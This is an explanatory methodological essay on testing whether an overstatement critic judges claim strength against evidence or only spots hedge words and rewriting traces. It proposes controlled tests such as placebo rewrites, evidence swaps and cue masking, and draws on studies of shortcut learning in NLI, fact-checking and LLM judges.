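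Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which every claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so the claim alone gives no clue to the label. A version of BERT trained with the evidence scored 86.2% on the ordinary two-label test but 58.3% on this one, where guessing would give 50%, so it had mostly not learned to use the evidence.

Xu and Gao found an even clearer case among language-model judges. In runs from the agent ALFAgent, inserting an error also removed the agent's written reasoning from every later step. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error in 310 of 311 runs. Judges that worked from a prompt alone, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored between 56% and 59%. Two small models fine-tuned on the labels scored at least 99.7%.

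When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. The prompted judges they retested lost at most 9. A classifier that had no information about where the reasoning stopped also lost 9 points, so the added text accounts for only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' losses.

Whether an overstatement critic was trained on the edits affects how to interpret a small gap. A critic that has never seen a rewritten claim may tie with a word list because both respond to words like "clearly". A critic trained on thousands of rewrites could easily have learned the list itself, and training would do little to teach it more if the listed words already distinguish the two versions in nine pairs out of ten.

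### The case that the cues carry most of the strength

The other reading of a near-tie is more favourable to the critic. Hedges and boosters are part of what makes a claim weak or strong, unlike a missing block of reasoning, which is an accidental trace of editing. A careful reader, like the list, would pick "clearly reduces" as a stronger claim than "may reduce". If someone asked to strengthen claims does so mostly by changing hedges, even a perfect judge of claim strength will agree with the list on most pairs.

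Gururangan and colleagues make a similar point about their own Easy examples. The word "animal" helps predict the label because people often used it to generalize from "dog", but "animal" does follow from "dog", and a model should learn that. The researchers warn that removing such examples could keep a model from learning it.

A model can also succeed without the full input by reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave language models the answer options of a multiple-choice test without the question. The models' written reasoning suggested that they sometimes worked out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem than relying on superficial patterns, but their argument depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the models reached their answers. A capable critic might likewise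 recognize an exaggerated medical claim because it knows the field.

A strong baseline also doesn't prove that a full model relies on the same shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 600 examples that a partial-input model or a bag of words had answered correctly. They left the sentence containing the clue unchanged and edited the context so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignored the context would keep its old answer and be wrong.

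RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary data, was right on about 73% of the edited SNLI examples and 75% of the rest. A bag-of-words model with the same full input was right on 16% and 24%. So RoBERTa had learned to use the context despite the artifacts. The title overstates this a little, because RoBERTa's accuracy was only 42% when the edit changed the answer from "neither" to "follows". The artifacts probably still had some influence.

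These results differ so much from those of Schuster and colleagues that no general rule about partial-input baselines seems safe. The difference may come from how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training. Partial-input models get about 70% of SNLI right. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa got 79.1% on the two-label version of FEVER from the claim alone. In the ALFAgent runs, the rule about missing reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Across these three datasets, models seem to rely more on the shortcut as its accuracy rises, as expected if a model learns the full task only when the shortcut leaves enough errors to correct. Three datasets with different models and different numbers of labels can't establish this. But if it's right, a critic trained on edits that a word list can identify 91% of the time is at considerable risk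 of relying on the listed words.

A near-tie with the word list is a reason to suspect that a trained critic relies on hedge and booster words, but it isn't enough to reject the critic. High accuracy on pairs without these cues would remove most of that suspicion. It wouldn't show that the critic can recognize overstatement, because the pair test doesn't require it to read the evidence.

### The gap over a claim-only baseline

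Both claims in a pair come with the same evidence, and the stronger claim is always the overstated one, so a detector that ranks claims by strength alone could get every pair right. To find out whether the evidence matters, researchers need to test the critic on one claim at a time and also compare it with a claim-only baseline, which is a model of the same kind trained on the same claims without their evidence.

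That gap is also sensitive to how someone builds the test. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports both versions of RoBERTa on FEVER:

| Labels | Claim only | Claim and evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported or refuted | 79.1% | 92.2% | 13.2 |
| Supported, refuted or not enough information | 61.5% | 88.9% | 27.4 |

Adding the third label doubled the gap, probably because it's hard to tell from a claim alone whether the evidence is sufficient. On two other datasets, the claim-only version did better than the full version, apparently because the second text wasn't evidence.

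A model can use its evidence and still have a small gap. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model, on 63 claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. The model scored 81.0% from the claims alone and 87.3% with the correct evidence, a difference of four claims. But when an automatic search supplied the evidence, accuracy fell to 38.1%. The prompt was the same each time, so the evidence affected the model's answers. The model probably did well without evidence because its training data included information about the claims. Such information would help much less with the results of a new trial.

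A wide gap does not prove that the critic weighs claims against evidence properly. On FEVER, models trained with evidence clearly outperformed claim-only models, but the models that Schuster and colleagues tested performed close to chance once the labels could no longer be predicted from the claims alone.

Researchers sometimes test a trained judge by removing part of its input, instead of training a new model without that part. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) did this with reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Deleting the question and leaving only the worked solution changed the scores relatively little. Unlike a claim-only baseline, which tests the data, this method tests the judge. The result is still ambiguous, because a worked solution often reveals the question. A claim about a migraine drug reveals much less about the size of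 the trial, so a critic whose scores hardly changed when the evidence was removed would be harder to defend.

### What a large gap rules out

A 25-point lead over a good word list shows only that a critic is using something other than the listed words. Suppose cues change in only 40% of pairs, so the list scores about 69%, and the rewriter makes the claim longer in 97% of pairs. A critic that always picks the longer sentence would score 97%, 28 points above the list. It would also do extremely well on cue-free pairs, even though it cannot judge claim strength.

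Length has been a useful shortcut in real datasets. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer followed from the premise. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), answer length detected a Llama model's false answers with an average AUROC of 0.671, close to the 0.678 of eRank, a much more elaborate method, but well below the best method's 0.784.

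Formatting can be a stronger clue than any word. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined datasets for training programs to tell human from machine writing. On one set of scientific abstracts, a bag-of-words model had an F1 of 0.880, while a model that used only 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the number of line breaks, scored 0.997. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks and double spaces of their source files, while the machine-written ones were clean blocks of text. Checking for a double space alone gave the right answer about 99% of the time. Without that check, a reader might have taken the surface model's lead over the bag of words as evidence that it measured style better.

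Not every detector uses these clues. Some models discard extra spaces when they break text into pieces, so they can't use this clue. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also changed the line breaks and other formatting of machine-written abstracts without changing any words. One public detector's average score for "machine-written" dropped by 0.20 to 0.27 more than it did under a control edit. The average score from another, RADAR, hardly changed.

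Fluency and a rewriting model's style are harder to control for, and using a second language model to write the test claims may not be enough. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained classifiers on hypotheses written by one language model and found that the classifiers did much better on hypotheses by other language models than on those by people. The models seem to share many giveaways. A critic could keep its large lead when the rewriter changes even if it depends on machine style.

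A claim-only baseline would catch most of these shortcuts, because length, fluency and style are visible in the claim. If a critic far outperforms the word list but only slightly outperforms the claim-only baseline, its advantage over the word list probably comes from the claim's wording or form and not from the evidence.

But a claim-only baseline can also miss a shortcut. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words together always predicted the label, but neither did alone. A model given only one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model given both could score 100% without understanding either.

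They found a milder version of this in SNLI itself. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the whole premise. A person would learn almost nothing from that noun, but the word "camera" helped the model decide that "The young boy is crying" was false, apparently because people in the training examples tended to smile at cameras.

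Overstatement data could easily contain a shortcut of this kind. Authors often take the wording of a conclusion from their own results, and a rewriter replaces some of it. The original would then share more words with the evidence than the strengthened version does. Similarly, in SNLI, 8.8% of the hypotheses that follow from their premise use only words found in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A critic that counted shared words could beat both the word list and the claim-only baseline by a wide margin, and it would look as if it had compared the claim with the evidence. A baseline that scores each claim only by its word overlap with the evidence would expose this shortcut, but Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every possible shortcut in advance.

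## Which controlled tests separate judging strength from spotting edits?

Rewriting a claim usually changes several things at once, so a controlled test changes only one thing about the claim or its evidence and checks whether the detector responds correctly.

The table lists six tests and the expected results for three simplified detectors. The strength judge measures how much a claim asserts but does not check it against the evidence. The edit spotter recognizes traces of the rewriting it saw in training. The word list detector counts listed hedges and boosters. A good critic compares the claim's strength with the evidence, so its results would match the "Correct result" column.

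| Test | What changes | Correct result | Strength judge | Edit spotter | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo rewrite | The rewriter rephrases a sound claim at the same strength | Still sound | Still sound | Overstated | Still sound, if the cues survive |
| Evidence swap | The evidence becomes strong enough for an overstated claim | Becomes sound | Still overstated | Still overstated | No change |
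| Cue-free strengthening | The claim gets stronger but keeps its listed cues | Becomes overstated | Becomes overstated | Depends on other traces | No change |
| Idle cue | A listed word appears but doesn't affect the claim's strength | No change | No change | May change | Changes |
| Held-out edit | The claim gets stronger in a way that training never covered | Becomes overstated | Becomes overstated | Often misses it | Depends on the cues |
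| Cue masking | Both versions lose their listed words | Only other differences count | Guesses if the cue was the only difference | May still find the edit | Guesses |

### Small edits with a known effect

These tests build on two related methods. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that the people who build a dataset edit some test items by hand, in small ways that usually change the right answer. The edited versions of an item form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%.

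Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used similar edits for training as well as testing. They paid people to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on 3,400 original reviews scored 80.4% on other originals but 59.6% on revised ones. When trained on the same number of reviews, half of them revised, it scored 81.5% on originals and 92.0% on revised ones. BERT, a larger pretrained model, had much less trouble with the revised reviews even when trained only on originals.

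A test for overstatement needs both edits that should change the detector's verdict and edits that shouldn't. The second kind includes rewording a claim without changing its strength and adding hedge or booster words that don't affect it. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) proposes a similar combination for detecting false news, with minimal edits that make a text false and paraphrases that preserve its meaning.

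Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Errors show that a model's decision boundary is wrong somewhere, but a perfect score doesn't prove the boundary is right, because nobody can write every possible edit. The same is true of all six tests here.

### Placebo rewrites

In a placebo rewrite, the model that strengthened the other claims rephrases a sound claim without changing its strength. The migraine claim might become "In adults, the drug may lower the frequency of migraines." This version has the rewriter's style but asserts no more than the original, so a critic that flags it is probably reacting to the rewriting. *Lost in Speech* used rewritten Russian news articles for the same purpose, and one detector flagged all of them.

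Placebos also make it possible to divide up a critic's apparent success. Let $O$, $P$ and $S$ be the shares of originals, placebos and strengthened claims that it flags. Then

$$S - O = (P - O) + (S - P).$$

Suppose these shares are 10%, 55% and 80% (invented figures). Rewriting then accounts for 45 points of the 70-point difference, and added strength accounts for the other 25.

The calculation assumes that the rewriter leaves the same traces in both tasks. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had to deal with such traces in *RATE*, when they measured which features of a text affect a reward model's score. They told GPT-4o to change one feature and nothing else, but it also corrected typos. So they had it rewrite each text twice, changing the feature and then changing it back, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

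In one test, researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change how each review began. The first letter should make no difference to the score, but comparing originals with rewrites still showed an effect, which grew as they added more typos. Comparing two rewrites of each review showed almost no effect.

The same method works for overstatement. The model strengthens a sound claim and then tones it down again, which produces a sound claim with the incidental changes that rewriting introduces. Reber and colleagues' proof assumes that these changes are the same in both directions, which may not be true here because toning a claim down tends to add words.

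Placebos can help with training too. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten detectors on real news written only by people and fake news written by both people and ChatGPT. On their larger dataset, the detectors caught at least 97.9% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human ones. They also did much worse on real news paraphrased by ChatGPT than on real news written by people. Adding paraphrased real news to the training data, labelled as real, reduced the bias. A critic trained this way needs to be tested on placebos from a different rewriter, because it has already learned to accept the first one's style.

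Edits written by people also leave detectable traces. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised film reviews from originals, it was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But their editors had changed reviews both from positive to negative and from negative to positive, so whether a review had been edited didn't predict its sentiment label. Synthetic overstatement data usually contains only edits that strengthen a claim, so a detector could score well just by spotting the edits.

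Some verdicts will change at random. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine recent language models as judges by repeating the same request, adding a random string to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments. On average, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts. The study selected items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rate on ordinary claims may be lower. If the critic is a language model working from a prompt, researchers should run it twice on the unchanged originals to measure this noise before interpreting the placebo results.

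People also need to read the placebos, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the strength of a claim, as "can reduce" is stronger than "may reduce". A critic can pass this test while relying entirely on cues. For example, one that only looks for "clearly" will accept every placebo that doesn't contain the word.

### Evidence swaps

An evidence swap keeps the claim word for word and changes the evidence until it warrants the claim. For Edit A ("clearly reduces"), conclusive trials in adults would do. Edit B ("may reduce", but in adults and children) needs different evidence, such as a small trial that enrolled both groups and found a slight, inconclusive reduction in each. Combining the three claims with three bodies of evidence gives nine verdicts:

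| Claim | 84 adults, inconclusive | Conclusive trials in adults | Small trial in adults and children, inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sound | Sound, if too cautious | Sound |
| Edit A | Overstated | Sound | Overstated |
| Edit B | Overstated | Overstated | Sound |

The strength judge and the edit spotter would each flag both edits regardless of the evidence, which gets seven of the nine right. The word list flags only Edit A and gets six. All three therefore look fairly good on accuracy, but none is consistent in Gardner and colleagues' sense, because they all make at least one error on each edited claim.

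Kaushik and colleagues showed how a model that ignores the evidence scores on such a test in natural language inference. They had people change the correct label of each sentence pair by revising only the first sentence. A model trained only on the second sentences scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on the revised ones, well below the one in three expected from guessing. Its answers stayed the same, so it could be right only on pairs it had previously got wrong. BERT, which saw both sentences, went from 90.4% to 54.3%, so it was clearly using the first sentence, though not reliably.

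*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) used Wikipedia revisions to create evidence swaps on a large scale. Annotators wrote claims that one version of a sentence supported and the other refuted, avoiding exact phrases where they could so that word overlap wouldn't reveal the answer. A model trained on the FEVER fact-checking dataset changed its verdict only 56% of the time when the evidence changed. Adding the new examples to its training raised this to 86% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims by less than a point. So if a critic fails the evidence swap, training on swapped evidence may well help.

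This is the only one of the six tests that requires the critic to read the evidence, but a critic may need to read very little of it. If conclusive evidence always comes from large trials, the critic can pass by flagging emphatic claims about small ones. The test should therefore include some large trials that found no effect, for which Edit A is still an overstatement. The evidence should also consist mainly of numbers. If the conclusive version contains the word "clearly", the critic could just match it to the same word in the claim.

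### Cue-free strengthening

Edit B strengthens the original without changing its cues, by widening the population. Two other kinds of cue-free edit are:

- Turning a correlation into a cause: "Taking the drug may be linked to fewer migraines" becomes "Taking the drug may prevent migraines".
- Dropping a condition: "The drug may reduce migraine frequency in adults who take it daily" loses its last four words.

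Using several kinds of edit also controls for length, because Edit B lengthens the original claim while removing a condition shortens it. Edits that narrow a claim by adding words, such as "with chronic migraine", are useful for the same reason.

Widening a group doesn't always strengthen a claim. "The drug helped some patients" covers more people than "The drug helped some adults" but is the weaker claim, because it would still be true if the drug had helped only children. A good rule is that the stronger version should imply the weaker one but not be implied by it.

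Edits to strength seem particularly hard to get right. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, had GPT-4.1 make small misleading changes to paragraphs of financial news. Some edits reversed a direction, altered a number or changed the explanation of an event. Others exaggerated an assessment, for example by changing a policy that might lead to losses into one that put a company at risk of bankruptcy. After one expert corrected the edits, a second checked a sample and accepted 38 of 47 exaggerations (81%), compared with 93% to 96% of the other kinds.

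Jiang and colleagues also tested 14 language models on single paragraphs, without any evidence. The best was right 53.6% of the time, and GPT-5.2 only 45.7%. When the models saw both versions and had to name the type of change, most scored above 85%. Jiang and colleagues interpret the difference as a failure to doubt plausible text. But many of the single paragraphs probably contained no sign of an edit. If an edit changes revenue growth from 8% to 28%, even a careful reader can't tell without another source. The models also had to answer different questions in the two tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable. An overstatement critic should therefore be given the evidence and tested on single claims as well as pairs, since a pair reveals what changed.

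If a detector catches overstatements made without adding or removing any listed words, it isn't relying on the list. It could still be flagging unlisted words such as "children" or "prevent" wherever they appear, so the test also needs some claims in which those words are justified.

### Idle cues

An idle cue is a listed word that doesn't affect the strength of the claim. "May" is idle when it expresses permission. "Clearly" isn't a booster in "not clearly", which expresses doubt. Each score below is the number of boosters minus the number of hedges, with no rule for negation. The evidence is the inconclusive trial of 84 adults.

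| Sentence | Word-list score | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug may reduce migraine frequency in adults." | −1 | Sound |
| "The drug, which patients may take with food, reduces migraine frequency in adults." | −1 | Overstated |
| "The drug did not clearly reduce migraine frequency in adults." | +1 | Sound |

The extra clause in the second sentence might affect the critic for reasons other than the word "may". A version with "which patients take with food" controls for this because it drops only that word.

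*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers and asked language models whether the answers were correct. The models should have ignored these phrases, which don't affect whether an answer is correct. An overstatement critic should respond to them, because they change how strong a claim is.

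Llama-3-8B, a small model, accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers when they contained no hedges or expressions of confidence, 90.1% when they contained expressions of confidence, and 47.8% when they contained hedges. For the larger Llama-3-70B, hedges lowered the figure only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges weren't swayed. Both models are old, so these figures may not apply to current judges.

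The hedges made Llama-3-8B reject more answers of every kind, so it also looked better at finding wrong answers, with its accuracy on them rising from 46.8% to 87.2%. Idle-cue tests therefore need to include both sound and overstated claims.

Even a perfect result here is modest evidence, because it shows only that the critic can tell a real hedge from an idle one, which hedge detectors from around 2010 could already do fairly well. The critic could still treat every real hedge as proof that a claim is sound.

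### Held-out edits

Researchers leave one kind of edit out of the critic's training data and then test the critic on it. For instance, they might train it only on claims that lost a hedge and test it on claims whose scope was widened. A critic that has only learned to spot deleted hedges should do badly.

Paired training data can actively teach a model to ignore whatever the edits leave alone. Let $s$ measure the scope of a claim, and let the label $y$ be −1 for the sound version and +1 for the overstated one. If the rewriter only deletes hedges, both versions have the same scope, so the average of $sy$ over the pair is

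$$\frac{s(-1) + s(+1)}{2} = 0.$$

Scope is then uncorrelated with the label, even if broad claims are often overstated in real text. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) used a simple linear model of this kind to show that editing only some of the relevant features can make a trained model perform worse than one trained on unedited data.

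They then tested this with RoBERTa on natural language inference. Each version of the model was trained on 1,400 examples, and the figures are accuracy percentages averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Tested on insertions | Tested on word replacements | Tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Insertions | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Word replacements | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |
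| Phrase replacements | 76.4 | 77.1 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions helped the model with other insertions but left its accuracy on negations 14 points below that of the model trained on unedited examples. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because they are a broad category that overlaps with the others. Researchers who hold out a kind of edit should check for such overlap. For example, replacing "may reduce in adults" with "reduces in all patients" both deletes a hedge and widens the scope.

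Transfer was better in a second experiment, on answering yes-or-no questions, where training on word replacements improved accuracy on all four other kinds of edit. This may be because only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, which left the model plenty of unedited text to learn from.

Using more varied edits also seems to help. When Joshi and He included more kinds of edit but kept the number of examples fixed, the model did better on a different inference dataset. *CORE* (2022) also attributes part of its gains to more diverse edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger, more natural changes to film reviews, and in some settings models trained on these examples did better than models trained on edits made by people.

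Edits can strengthen an existing shortcut. In Joshi and He's edited data, sentences with "not" or "no" were contradictions even more often than in the original data. On a test where these words were misleading, training on the edited data lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6%. Training a critic on claims strengthened mainly by adding "clearly" could have a similar effect.

Schuster and colleagues found another case of poor transfer. A paraphrase classifier trained on sentences altered by methods such as swapping words had an F1 of 93.4 on similar data, but 60.5 when it had to decide whether a Wikipedia revision changed a fact. A rule that only measured how much text had changed scored 63.6 on the Wikipedia task.

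A critic that fails on held-out scope edits may have learned a shortcut, or it may never have had a chance to learn about scope. Training a second critic on the same number of examples, with scope edits included, shows whether the task is learnable. Success is also ambiguous if one model wrote all the edits, because the critic may be recognizing that model's style in both the training and test claims.

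### Cue masking

Cue masking removes every listed hedge and booster and then runs the critic again. Deleting the words is not enough, because the verb ending can still identify the edited version. Without "may", the original becomes "The drug reduce migraine frequency in adults", while Edit A without "clearly" becomes "The drug reduces migraine frequency in adults". The verbs in both versions therefore need the same form.

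After masking, the two sentences are identical, so no detector can tell them apart. A fall to 50% accuracy on such pairs isn't evidence of a shortcut, because masking has removed a real difference in strength. Masking may also make the original label wrong. "The drug reduces migraine frequency in adults" is too strong for the 84-adult trial, so a detector is right to start flagging the original once it is masked.

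Masking is more useful for finding other traces of the rewriter, such as changes in word order or punctuation that don't affect strength. If the critic still picks the edited version well over half the time after masking, it must be using something besides the listed cues. That could be an unlisted booster or the rewriter's style, and reading a sample of the pairs should help show which.

Kaushik and colleagues ran a similar test. They took the original film reviews, removed the passages that editors had changed, and trained new models on the rest. The editors had kept this remaining text when they reversed each review, so it fitted either label. Three simple models still scored between 57.8% and 60.2% on complete reviews, so the remaining text contained some clues to the label. BERT scored 49.2%, perhaps because it was less sensitive to those clues, or only because training on text with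 gaps prepared it badly for complete reviews.

Cue-free pairs check the method. Masking "may" in both the original and Edit B leaves the difference between them unchanged, so a critic that judges strength should still prefer Edit B. If accuracy drops on these pairs, masking has probably damaged the sentences, or the critic was relying on "may" together with the change in scope.

### Which tests to run first

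The tests take very different amounts of money and time. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, so a few hundred placebos would cost almost nothing, though checking them takes time. Gardner and colleagues estimate that for many datasets a person can write roughly 1,000 contrast items in a week. Medical claims would probably take longer because someone has to compare each one with the evidence. Training a new critic for held-out edits may cost the most.

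With limited resources, a sensible order is:

1. Sort the existing test pairs by whether a listed cue changes, and score the critic on the cue-free ones. This requires no new text.
2. Write about 200 placebos. The margin of error on the share that the critic flags is then at most 7 points. If it flags far more placebos than originals, its scores on other edits by the same rewriter are hard to interpret, and the training data need fixing first.
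3. Swap the evidence for about 100 claims, including some large trials with no effect. A critic that fails may still be useful for ranking claims by strength, but it isn't detecting overstatement.
4. Have people write cue-free edits, preferably of kinds that the training data lacked. These also serve as held-out edits, without the cost of training another critic.
5. Add a few dozen idle cues, especially if the critic will read text that uses hedge words in unfamiliar ways.
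6. Use masking if the critic does well on the original pairs and it's still unclear which traces it uses.
7. Train new critics with one kind of edit left out, if the original training data already covered every kind of strengthening that matters.

If there is time for only two new tests, they should be the placebo rewrites and the evidence swap. A detector that only spots edits fails both. A detector that judges how strong a claim is but ignores the evidence fails the evidence swap. A word list can pass the placebo rewrites but also fails the evidence swap.

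## Do the results carry over to overstatements nobody planted?

In all the controlled tests above, someone altered the claims or the evidence on purpose. Overstatements that authors, press officers and journalists write on their own are a harder test, because a critic that only recognizes traces of rewriting won't find any in them. But their labels are less certain. Someone who strengthens a sound claim knows which version is stronger, but deciding whether a claim found in a paper is overstated takes judgment, and careful judges often disagree. A low score on natural claims may therefore be due as much to poor labels as to a poor critic.

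Natural text can have shortcuts too. In one round of work on promotional adjectives in grant applications, Batalo and colleagues told their annotators to treat exaggerated adjectives such as "revolutionary" and "unprecedented" as hype. One annotator looked for justified uses, against the guidelines, but the group resolved the disagreement in discussion. All 200 sentences containing "revolutionary", "unprecedented", "unparalleled" or "groundbreaking" ended up labeled "hype", so a list of those four adjectives reproduces the labels on that part of the data perfectly.

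### Press releases and their abstracts

The best-known test on natural exaggeration is *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021). It uses 663 pairs, each with the main conclusion of a health study's abstract and the matching sentence from its press release. Experts in two earlier projects had graded the strength of both. Wright and Augenstein converted the grades to four levels, from a statement of no relationship to an unqualified statement of cause, and compared them. The press release was stronger in 144 pairs ("exaggerates"), weaker in 113 ("downplays") and equal in 406 ("same").

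These labels record the difference in claim strength between two texts, regardless of the study's results. If a press release faithfully repeats an abstract's overclaim, the label is "same". A detector could therefore score 100% by grading claim strength perfectly, without using any evidence from the study.

Wright and Augenstein trained RoBERTa in two ways. One version took both sentences as input and predicted a label directly. The other graded each sentence separately, and a program compared the grades. They also tried PET, which turns each example into a sentence with a blank for the model to fill, and their own extension, MT-PET, which trains on both tasks at once. The scores are macro F1 over the three labels.

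| Training method | Label chosen directly | Strength graded, then compared |
|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised training, few examples | 29.05 | 49.03 |
| PET, few examples | 39.12 | 56.57 |
| MT-PET, few examples | 47.35 | 57.44 |
| Plain supervised training, 4,500 graded sentences | n/a | 58.66 |
| MT-PET, 4,500 graded sentences | n/a | 61.11 |

The score rose to 47.35 from 29.05, which was only slightly better than the score of about 25 that a detector would get on this mix of labels by always answering "same". Grading each sentence separately worked much better, and the choice of training method then mattered less. Wright and Augenstein point out that the comparison favours grading, partly because the labels come from grades and partly because the program needs to get only the direction of the difference right.

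They didn't test a word list, but the grading approach shows how to do it. Let $S$ be the number of boosters minus the number of hedges, and score both texts:

$$D = S(\text{press release}) - S(\text{abstract}).$$

The list answers "exaggerates" if $D$ is positive, "downplays" if it is negative and "same" if it is zero. Here are three invented pairs:

| Abstract | Press release | $D$ | Correct label |
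|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug may reduce migraine frequency." | "The drug reduces migraine frequency." | +1 | Exaggerates |
| "The drug was associated with fewer migraines." | "The drug prevents migraines." | 0 | Exaggerates |
| "The drug may reduce migraine frequency." | "The drug could mean fewer migraines." | 0 | Same |

The list misses the second pair because neither sentence contains a hedge or booster. A fairer baseline for these data would also look up words for relationships. It would grade "associated with" and "linked to" as correlation, a causal verb after "may" or "could" as a conditional cause, and a causal verb alone as a plain cause. *A Simple Three-Step Approach for the Automatic Detection of Exaggerated Statements* (Patro and Baruah, 2021) covers similar pairs of journal and news statements. According to Batalo and colleagues, Patro and Baruah's method extracts relation phrases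 with a language model and uses them to classify strength, which suggests that such phrases are useful.

Such a lookup might do well where the trained models did worst. Every model tended to get pairs wrong when one text made a plain causal claim and the other a conditional one, and such claims often differ by only one word, like "may".

If the list lacked "could", $D$ would be +1 for the third pair, which would wrongly count as an exaggeration. Choi and colleagues found that hedges learned from biomedical papers worked much better on scientific abstracts than on newspapers. A list that misses more hedges in press releases than in abstracts will make the press releases look more exaggerated than they are, so its words need checking on both kinds of text.

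### Newer pairs from news and Twitter

Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, studied more than causal claims. They paired each of 800 findings from papers in medicine, psychology, biology and computer science with a news report or tweet about it. Crowdworkers with a degree in a relevant field judged causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism.

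About half of the reports were more general than the paper, for example by turning a finding about fathers into one about parents. The share was 42.5% for news and 67.4% for tweets. Reports were more certain than the paper in 33% of pairs, and strengthened the claim to a causal one in about 13%. Wührl and colleagues had left out pairs in which the report nearly copied the paper, so the rates for all reporting are probably lower. A list of hedges and boosters can't detect the most common of these three changes, the shift to a more general claim, and a critic trained mostly on deleted hedges would be poorly prepared for it too.

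Generality was also hard for the models. The best fine-tuned model had a macro F1 of 0.47 for generality, compared with 0.57 for causality and 0.59 for certainty. Three open models given the annotators' instructions did worse on all three, but they date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

Some of these low scores come from inconsistent labels. Agreement between annotators was only slight to fair, with a kappa of about 0.2 for causality, certainty and generality. This also casts doubt on one of the study's main results, that 54% of reports changed the causal relationship. Annotators labelled the paper's finding and the report's finding separately, so a pair could get two different labels because people read the same kind of sentence differently. Wührl and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by combining several annotators' labels and giving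 more weight to the reliable ones. The figure for generality is safer in this respect because annotators compared the two texts side by side.

### How far people disagree about strength

Authors' revisions are another natural source of stronger and weaker claims. Tan and Lee (2014), in *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing*, compared the first and last versions of papers posted online in 2011. They sampled 500 pairs of matching sentences from the abstracts and introductions, and nine people recruited online judged whether each revision was stronger, weaker or unchanged in strength.

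Kappa was 0.242. In 114 of the 500 pairs, no answer got five of the nine votes. In the other 386, the majority called the revision stronger in 194 pairs, weaker in 93 and unchanged in 99.

Some of the majority verdicts are more worrying than the split ones. One revision added a condition that made a mathematical result cover fewer cases, and most people called it stronger. One said the new phrase, "not totally disconnected", made the sentence sound more impressive. Another revision changed "experiments" to "one experimental data set", and most people called that stronger because it was more specific. Tan and Lee noticed a tendency to judge longer sentences as stronger. Many readers might also think a claim about "adults with chronic migraine" is stronger than one about "adults", although the first claim asserts less.

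Tan and Lee chose non-experts because they wanted to know how the public reads scientific claims. They also told the labellers to count a revision as stronger if it made the work sound more important or novel, which is broader than claim strength as defined here. Experts with a narrower definition would probably agree more. But the result is a reason not to have untrained readers label a natural test set, since a critic that scores longer sentences higher could be rated as accurate for matching their mistakes. The revisions also don't show which claims are overstated, since a new experiment may justify an author's stronger wording.

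Noisy labels have a less obvious effect on the comparison with a word list, which is to shrink the gap. Suppose that annotators' ratings correlate with each other at $R$ and that their errors are independent. A detector whose scores have a correlation of $r$ with the true strength will then have an expected correlation with one annotator's ratings of

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{R}.$$

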